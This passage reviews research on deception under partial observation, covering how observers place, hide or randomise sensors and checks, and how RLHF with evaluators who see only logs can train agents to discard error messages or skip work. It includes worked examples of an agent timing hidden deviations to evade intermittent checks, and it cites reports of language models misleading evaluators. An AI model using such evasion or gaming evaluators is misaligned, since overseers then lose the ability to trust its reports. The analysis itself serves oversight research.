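Suppose the corridor observer can run only one sensor per trip, either the main-or-side sensor or the mat in corridor B. An agent that knows which one is on can take C unnoticed on 50% of trips with the main-or-side sensor and 70% with the mat. If the observer instead chooses the sensor by a secret coin toss before each trip, only the reference policy matches the expected reports of both sensors. An agent that still takes C on half its trips is hardest to detect when it takes A on about 33% of all trips and B on about 17%, but this still gives the observer an average of 0.052 nats of evidence per trip. By the earlier conversion,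 the observer's suspicion rises from 1% to 50% after about 90 trips.

The observer doesn't have to hide that it owns both sensors, or how often it uses each. It has to hide only the current choice. If the agent could see the coin, it would adapt to whichever sensor was on and take C on 60% of its trips without leaving evidence. Switching also achieves nothing if the sensors share a blind spot, as two sensors on corridor A would. (Fu's sensors on the grid switched at random too, but none of the three layouts was fixed, so the results don't show how much the switching helped.)

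### A sensor the attacker does not know about

An observer can also hide the existence of a sensor. Udupa, Hemida and colleagues (2024) study the value of doing so in *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs*, though in a different situation. A defender, such as a drone, uses its limited sensors to work out its own position and wants to reach a goal with probability one. The attacker sees the defender's position, actions and sensor queries, and tries to stop it by jamming sensors.

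At each step, the defender chooses an action and a few sensors to query. After the defender moves, the attacker jams some sensors, and the defender receives reports from the rest. Each report indicates only whether the defender is in the area the sensor covers. Jamming can suppress a report but not falsify one, so the true state always stays in the defender's belief set.

At first, the attacker doesn't know that one of the sensors exists. This makes the interaction a hypergame, a game that the players understand differently. The defender knows both the true game and the attacker's incomplete version of it, so it can predict which sensors the attacker will want to jam.

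The game has two phases. The first lasts until the defender queries the hidden sensor, which reveals it to the attacker. In the second, the attacker knows the whole game but can't jam the revealed sensor right away, perhaps because it first has to install equipment nearby. The defender knows how long this delay is.

The algorithm solves the second phase first. For each combination of true state, belief set and time since the reveal, it computes whether the defender can still reach the goal with probability one. If so, that combination becomes a target for the defender in the first phase, when the attacker takes only actions that make sense given its own view of the situation. The solution specifies when the defender should query the hidden sensor.

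Udupa and colleagues prove that a defender who wants certainty gains nothing by acting unexpectedly before that point and so showing the attacker that its picture is wrong. If the defender can already guarantee a win without the hidden sensor, it has no need for surprise. Otherwise, the only moves that would look irrational to the attacker are those that eliminate every chance of success, even with perfect sensing. The hidden sensor therefore helps only from starting points where the defender might reach the goal without it but can't be sure to.

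In a small example, the defender starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 or 3 whatever action it takes. In state 2, action b leads to the goal and action a to a dead end, and in state 3 the outcomes are swapped. Only the hidden sensor can distinguish the two states. An attacker that knew about this sensor would jam it, and the defender would have to guess. If the attacker needs one step to react, the defender can query the sensor on its first move, learn which state it is in and choose the right action.

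Udupa and colleagues then tried two larger cases. One was a network of 25 nodes with five sensors, one of them hidden. The other was a grid of 36 cells on which the defender sometimes slips sideways. It had four sensors, two of them hidden, and using either one revealed both. In each case the attacker could jam one sensor at a time. These are the numbers of starting points from which the defender is certain to succeed:

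| Hidden sensors | Attacker's delay | Network (25 nodes) | Grid (36 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | 9 | 6 |
| Yes | 0 steps | 9 | 6 |
| Yes | 1 step | 12 | 8 |
| Yes | 2 steps | 12 | 12 |
| Yes | 3 steps | 15 | 14 |

With a delay of three steps, the hidden sensors turned half of the in-between nodes on the network and 8 of the 19 in-between cells on the grid into certain wins. Both cases are illustrations, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen in other layouts.

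Without a delay, hiding a sensor doesn't help the defender, because the attacker sees the query and jams the sensor before the first report arrives. A delay of one step gives the defender one safe report, and a delay of two steps gives it two. On the grid, for example, a defender starting in cell 21 needs a hidden sensor on its first move to find out where it has landed. If it has landed in cell 15, it needs the sensor again on the next move. The attacker can jam that second report if the delay is one step but not if it is two, so cell 21 is a winning start only with the longer delay.

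The results also depend on the attacker suspecting nothing. An attacker who suspected a hidden sensor still couldn't jam it without finding it, but could shorten the delay by keeping a spare jammer ready. A defender who overestimated the delay might then reveal the sensor too early and lose the reports it was counting on.

An observer watching for deception may be able to keep its sensor secret for longer. In this model, a query reveals the sensor, but a camera that silently records which corridor the agent takes reveals nothing until the observer acts on the recording. An agent that believes the building has only a main-or-side sensor, and so has moved all its B trips to C, would reveal its deception to this observer within about seven trips. But once a guard stops the agent, anyone who hears about it can plan for the camera.

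### Mistaking attacks for faults

An observer with limited sensors can also be wrong about why they fail. Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, consider a planner who chooses which sensors to query and knows that they sometimes fail, but believes the failures are random. An attacker is actually causing them and knows what the planner believes.

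This planner prepares for every sensor failure that the attacker could cause. In one example, a move may leave the planner in state 0, 1 or 2, and states 1 and 2 require opposite actions. One pair of sensors identifies the state if both work, but if a particular one of them fails, the planner may be unable to tell state 1 from state 2. It therefore queries a different pair, which lets it tell those two states apart whichever sensor fails.

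The planner wrongly assumes that sensor failures are random and will end, when an attacker can block a report forever. If failures were random, every sensor would eventually work, so a plan that kept trying until a report got through would succeed with probability one.

A four-state example shows what this costs. The planner knows that it is in state 0. It acts and queries its sensors, and the attacker jams the one that would distinguish state 0 from state 1. The planner tries again, and the attacker jams the same sensor. In three situations, the planner believes that it is certain to reach the goal, but the attacker can keep it away for ever:

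- The planner is in state 0 and knows it.
- The planner is in state 0 but thinks it may be in state 1.
- The planner is in state 1 but thinks it may be in state 0.

Kulkarni and colleagues use the term "cost of unawareness" for situations that the planner counts as sure wins but the attacker can turn into sure losses.

A planner that kept a record of the failures would have good reason to doubt that they were random. If a sensor failed independently 30% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 170,000. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest using the record to infer the rule behind the failures, then comparing that rule with the attack they computed. But this works only after the attack has continued for some time, and the mission may have a deadline.

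A planner that knows about sensor attacks can often avoid the loss they would cause, even if it hides nothing from the attacker. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five sensors and an attacker who sees everything. Without attacks, the planner is certain to reach its goal from five starting states. If the attacker can jam only two particular sensors, one at a time, the planner can still guarantee reaching its goal from all five. In one of these states, three of the planner's four possible sensor queries are safe without attacks. The attacks make one of the three unsafe, so the planner uses the other two. If the attacker can jam any one sensor at a time, the planner can no longer guarantee reaching its goal from that state, but it still can from the other four.

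### Not knowing when the observer looks

An observer with good sensors may be unable to use them all the time, so the agent's uncertainty may be about when it looks. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, each check comes at least L and at most U steps after the last one. Nobody tells the agent at the time whether the observer is looking. If every gap from L to U is equally likely, the chance of a check k steps after the last one, given that none has happened since, is

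h(k) = 1/(U − k + 1) for k from L to U, and zero before that.

With L = 3 and U = 6, for instance, the chance of a check is zero for the first two steps after the previous one, then 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% at steps three to six. The agent multiplies the evidence that its next step would give an observer by the chance that the observer sees it. A deviation that would give 1 nat of evidence if seen therefore adds nothing to the expected evidence at the first step, 0.25 nats at the third and 1 nat at the sixth. The agent should act on its hidden aim early in the gap and return to the reference policy as the next check approaches.

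To time its deviations this well, the agent has to know when the last check took place. Otherwise it can only use the long-run average of one check every 4.5 steps, or a 22% chance at every step. An observer who leaves no trace of its checks therefore removes the safe steps. Checking with the same probability at every step also removes them, even if the agent notices each check, because the time of the last check then doesn't help it predict the next. But some gaps between checks will be very long with this method.

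In the experiments, the agent could gain more while still looking compliant at the checks as the range of possible gaps between checks widened. But wider ranges also made the checks less frequent, so this result is not evidence against making checks unpredictable.

In the corridor example, suppose the observer has no permanent sensor but sees which corridor the agent takes on one trip in ten. If the observer always checks every tenth trip, the agent can take C on the other nine and follow the reference policy on the tenth, producing no evidence. If the observer picks the trips at random, an agent that takes C even half the time produces at least 0.022 nats of evidence per trip on average. The observer's suspicion would rise from 1% to 50% after about 200 trips, or 20 checks.

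Field evidence suggests that people exploit predictable checks as well. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes inspectors who enforced a ban on selling hake, a fish, and varied the frequency and predictability of their market visits. Vendors hid fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. They apparently learned from the frequent, regular visits when to expect the next one. Freezing the fish, another way around the rules, also rose from 7.2% to 10% over the month on the predictable schedule.

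### Is secrecy worth it?

The answer depends partly on whether the observer wants to catch deviations or prevent them. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, compared ticket inspectors with and without uniforms, using 178,686 inspection records from a Swiss bus company. They estimate that uniforms reduced the number of fare evaders caught by 0.156 per hour of inspection, or about 26% of the average. They also interpret this reduction as deterrence, since some passengers who see a uniform may decide to pay.

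The researchers calculated that the arrangement catching the most people would use plain clothes in 91.8% of cases. But that calculation leaves out the benefit of passengers paying because they see an inspector. It also depends on the assumption that inspections with and without uniforms were otherwise comparable after adjustment for differences between the bus lines and in earlier inspections.

Plain-clothes inspectors keep their value better than a hidden sensor does, because passengers already know that such inspectors exist but still can't tell who is one on the next bus. The coin toss and the random checks have the same advantage, since the observer can publish the method and still surprise the agent each time.

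Publishing the method can even help. In *security games*, a defender divides limited patrols among several targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. A defender who assigns patrols every day can build a reputation for covering each target with a certain probability. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that this reputation can benefit the defender, who can then influence the attacker by sticking to a strategy that would not otherwise be its best reply.

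For example, suppose a guard loses 1 point for each check of corridor C and 10 points for each unchecked intrusion, while a check in time prevents the damage. The agent gains 1 point from an unchecked intrusion and loses 4 if the guard catches it. If the guard credibly announces that it will check 21% of the time, the agent would lose slightly on average by going in, so it stays out, and the guard loses an average of 0.21 points per trip. Without a credible announcement, this arrangement is unstable, because a guard who expects the agent to stay out has no reason to check. The two sides then settle at checks 20% of the time and intrusions 10% of the time, and the guard loses an average of 1 point per trip.

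A sensor that distinguishes the relevant states does not need to be secret. In the corridor example, if the observer adds a sensor that separates B from C to the main-or-side sensor, the agent cannot hide extra trips through C, however much it knows about the layout. This works as long as nobody can jam the sensors or, as in the museum example, alter their readings. An observer who wants to prevent the extra trips and can afford such a sensor is safer installing it openly.

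An announced sensor may not reveal whether the agent is deceptive, though. A deceptive agent that knows about the sensor can take each corridor as often as an obedient one would, so the observer never learns about its hidden aim. An observer that has to decide whether to trust the same agent in another building with fewer sensors therefore has a reason to keep the new sensor secret for the first few trips and announce it afterwards.

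## Can training AI on partly observed behaviour produce this deception?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball. The training relied on people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, rather than on a written formula for a good grasp. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators rewarded this because they could not judge depth from the video. Adding thick white lines to the picture fixed the problem by making depth easier to judge.

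In the planning work, a designer writes the deception into the agent's objective and gives the agent a model of the observer's sensors. Nobody did either for the robot hand, whose deception arose because the people rewarding it saw only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse when this kind of training goes wrong.

### What the ratings teach

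The robot hand learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator compares pairs of clips, and a learning algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains the evaluator's choices. The agent then learns by trial and error to maximise that reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Developers now widely use RLHF and its variants to train language models.

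The standard theory assumes that the evaluator sees the full history h and values it at G(h), the total reward. The evaluator prefers h to another history h′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(h) − G(h′)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a history worth two more points about 88% of the time. The learning algorithm can reverse this calculation and infer a difference of two points from an 88% preference. With enough comparisons, it recovers the value of every history up to a constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

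Lang and colleagues change one assumption. Their evaluator sees only the reports y and forms a belief B(h | y) about the history behind them. The evaluator then values the reports at the average of G under that belief. If the learning algorithm still assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it assigns each history h the apparent value

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | y) · G(h′),

where y stands for the reports that h produces and the sum runs over all histories h′. The agent then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, when it should maximise J, the average of G. It earns the value of the histories that the evaluator imagines.

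### Two ways to go wrong

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a history's value. Lang and colleagues define a history's overestimation error as G_obs(h) − G(h) and its underestimation error as G(h) − G_obs(h), with each set to zero if the difference is negative. Averaging these errors over a policy's runs gives the policy's overestimation error, E⁺, and underestimation error, E⁻.

Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with the truly best one. The policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, meaning that the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, meaning that the evaluator underestimates it less but it does worse by the evaluator's own values. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire one-hour meeting on last week's work when 15 minutes would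 do, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem assumes that each history always produces the same reports. Under that assumption, if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy.

The proof is short. For every history, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs(h) − G(h). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

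E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

Switching from the best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, either E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. If E⁺ rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has risen too. If E⁻ falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J has fallen.

### Discarding the error messages

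In the paper's main example, an agent prepares a computer to run programs on its graphics card. It first installs a driver, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a package called CUDA. The attempt earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can run the installation normally or add an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

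If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped after the driver, which is worth 1 point, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks both are equally likely values this log at −2. A log with a visible failure is worth −4, so the evaluator rates a failure higher when the agent hides it.

The table shows two cases. In case 1, the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a short log hides a failure. In case 2, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

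| What the agent does after installing the driver | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In case 1, the agent should try the installation and show any errors, but RLHF trains it to discard them. Its overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation. In case 2, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the suspicious evaluator rates stopping so badly that the agent scores higher by trying and visibly failing. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true value also falls, from 1 to −2.5, so this is overjustification.

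Greater suspicion therefore helps only in some situations. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer makes a policy look better once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 83%. Above that level, RLHF selects the right policy if the installation succeeds more than a third of the time. If it succeeds less often, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. Trying in secret always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success looks much better.

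This evaluator is easier to fool than the observers in the planning work, because it scores each log separately and doesn't expect any particular behaviour. In case 1, an observer who expected the agent to try CUDA with errors shown would catch the agent at the first short log, since an obedient agent never produces one. The trained agent has learned to get good ratings, which it can do without looking like an obedient agent.

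### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem describes the form a failure must take, but not how often RLHF fails or how badly. It doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is the best. But it depends less on perfect training than its wording suggests. The proof works for any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so it also covers a half-trained agent. Training still has to find such a policy, since an agent can't be rewarded for discarding error messages if it never tries doing so.

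The definitions also cover more than their names suggest. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The normal installation logs only errors, so a success leaves the same log as no attempt. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1, and each happens half the time. If the evaluator is 90% confident that a log without errors means success, an agent that skips NumPy appears to earn 4.5 points from this step.

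This is clearly deceptive inflation, but it also counts as overjustification under Lang and colleagues' results. If an agent tried the installation, the evaluator would underestimate it by 0.25 points on average, because the evaluator is not quite sure of the agent's successes. An agent that skips the work has no successes to underestimate, so its E⁻ is zero and it meets the definition of overjustification, even though it has not justified anything.

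An evaluator who compared logs across runs could catch this agent. An agent that really tried to install NumPy ten times would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting no error messages.

The formula for the evaluator's choices is another weak point. Real people do not weigh every possible history by its probability, and their choices do not follow the formula exactly. Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise under it. They also give an example in which no pattern of choices would help, and it is easy to adapt to the corridors.

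Suppose C is the best corridor, but an agent heading for C sometimes ends up in A. The evaluator's sensor reports "main" for A and "side" for both B and C, so the learning algorithm has to give B and C the same value. If "side" looks better than "main", the agent learns to take B, which always produces "side". If "main" looks better, it learns to take A. If they look equally good, C only ties with the others. A different formula for human choice would not fix this, because the sensor still could not distinguish B from C.

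The evaluator's knowledge of the agent matters more. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. In case 1, such an evaluator would know that the agent always discards its errors and would read every short log as a failure. The policy's apparent value would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues consider this evaluator unrealistic, but the result shows that the deception depends on the evaluator having outdated beliefs about what the agent has learned. Ma and colleagues' covert agent, by contrast, plans for an observer who already knows its policy.

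An agent can deceive in this way without intending to. Under the definition Lang and colleagues use, deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The robot hand fits this definition, though it probably had no concept of an evaluator. Its behaviour persisted only because it misled people, unlike that of the faulty robot, which drifts into corridor C by accident.

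The lack of intention matters most when the sensors change. A planner that knows about a new sensor can work out a new deception immediately, whereas an agent that has only learned which behaviour earns good ratings would probably need more training with the new sensor first.

### What experiments have measured

Lang and colleagues tested their two examples in simulation, using a computer to make the evaluator's choices according to the formula. They varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty for hidden errors or unwanted log messages. In the CUDA example, the agent switched policies exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four settings. These tests confirm the calculations and the learning procedure, but they can't show whether human evaluators behave like the model.

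Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence that training can reward misleading behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes two from 2024. In one, by Denison and colleagues, a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist. In the other, by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers to questions and programming tasks.

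Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring overestimation error in people. When every answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator is always certain, E⁺ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. But the evaluators faced a different difficulty from the people who watched the robot hand, because the evaluators could have found many of the mistakes with more time or skill. Neither would recover an error message that the agent has discarded.

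### Allowing for what the evaluator missed

The learning algorithm goes wrong partly because it is designed as if the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that if the algorithm is instead given exactly what the evaluator believes after each set of reports, it can sometimes recover the true values.

Two value functions lead to the same choices if their difference D averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the reports:

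Σ B(h | y) · D(h) = 0 for every y.

(Adding a constant to every value doesn't matter either.) Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity. They count only differences that could come from giving each state its own reward, because they assume the evaluator's values have this form. If zero is the only such difference, enough feedback determines the values up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback on the same reports can determine which values are right.

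In the corridors, let the evaluator believe after a "side" report that the agent took B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The table shows two sets of values that produce identical feedback:

| | A | B | C | Average value of "side" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Alternative values | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

More comparisons would only confirm that "side" is worth 0. If the learning algorithm settles on the alternative values, it sends the agent down C, the worst corridor. An algorithm built on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything would have chosen A, which is at least second best. Modelling the evaluator's limited view can therefore make matters worse unless the algorithm also handles the remaining uncertainty cautiously. Lang and colleagues give a similar example.

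The ambiguity can disappear even if some histories look the same. In the NumPy example, the algorithm can learn from other logs what stopping after installing Python is worth. If the evaluator is known to be 90% confident of a success and values the log without errors at 4.5 points more than stopping, a success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points. Timing can also help. If trips through B and C tend to take different amounts of time, the evaluator's belief after a short trip differs from its belief after a long one. The algorithm can then usually work out both values from two averages with different weights.

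In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded errors, so a dangerous ambiguity remains. If the evaluator thinks both cases equally likely, the feedback shows only that they are worth 10 points on average. They might be worth 10 each, or 110 with errors discarded and −90 with errors shown. Under the second set of values, the agent's best policy is to always discard its errors. A log that recorded the agent's commands would remove the ambiguity, as an extra sensor does in the corridors.

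Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of learning in simulation:

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Learned policy if the algorithm assumes full view | Learned policy if the algorithm knows the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure that a short log hides a failure | Discards errors | Discards errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure that a short log hides a failure | Tries with errors shown | Stops (best) |
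| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure that no error means success | Skips NumPy | Installs normally (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure that no error means success | Installs with a long log the evaluator dislikes | Installs normally (best) |

Knowing the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback there was still ambiguous. The same ambiguity explains why knowing the belief did not help in the first CUDA case, so the theory accounts for every result except the success in the second.

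In practice, the algorithm would have only a rough estimate of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The size of the resulting error depends on the case. In the NumPy example, if the estimate is 80% confidence when the evaluator is 90% confident, the inferred value of a success is 5.6 points instead of 5. If the estimate is 5% when the truth is 10%, the inferred value is 10 points, double the true value.

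### Modelling beliefs about features

Nobody could list an evaluator's beliefs about every possible history of a complex task, and no evaluator has beliefs that detailed. Lang and Forré therefore describe each history by a few features that the evaluator cares about. A history's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the evaluator believes are present.

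The same problem can arise when evaluators see everything but do not understand all of it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four pieces of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a security flaw, but the person does not notice it and rates all four as if they had none. The ratings therefore contain no information about how bad a security flaw would be, and are compatible even with a reward function that favours such flaws.

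Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the person notices, solves the problem. Suppose the person rates this piece −4 and gives a 1 to a piece that seems identical apart from the flaw. The flaw must then be worth −5. If the piece rated 1 is the one with the unnoticed flaw, the algorithm can correct its value to −4. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed were present.

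To make this correction, the algorithm has to know what the evaluator believed about each piece of code and find the flaw that the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by letting the algorithm use a richer set of features than the evaluator's, provided the evaluator's features and beliefs can be written as weighted sums of the richer ones. A richer set never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it, so the algorithm may need more varied feedback.

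Lang and Forré suggest taking these features from the internal representations of a large AI model. They point to research on sparse autoencoders, which translate such representations into concepts people can understand. The proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. It can correct for security flaws that people overlook, but only if the model's representations encode those flaws.
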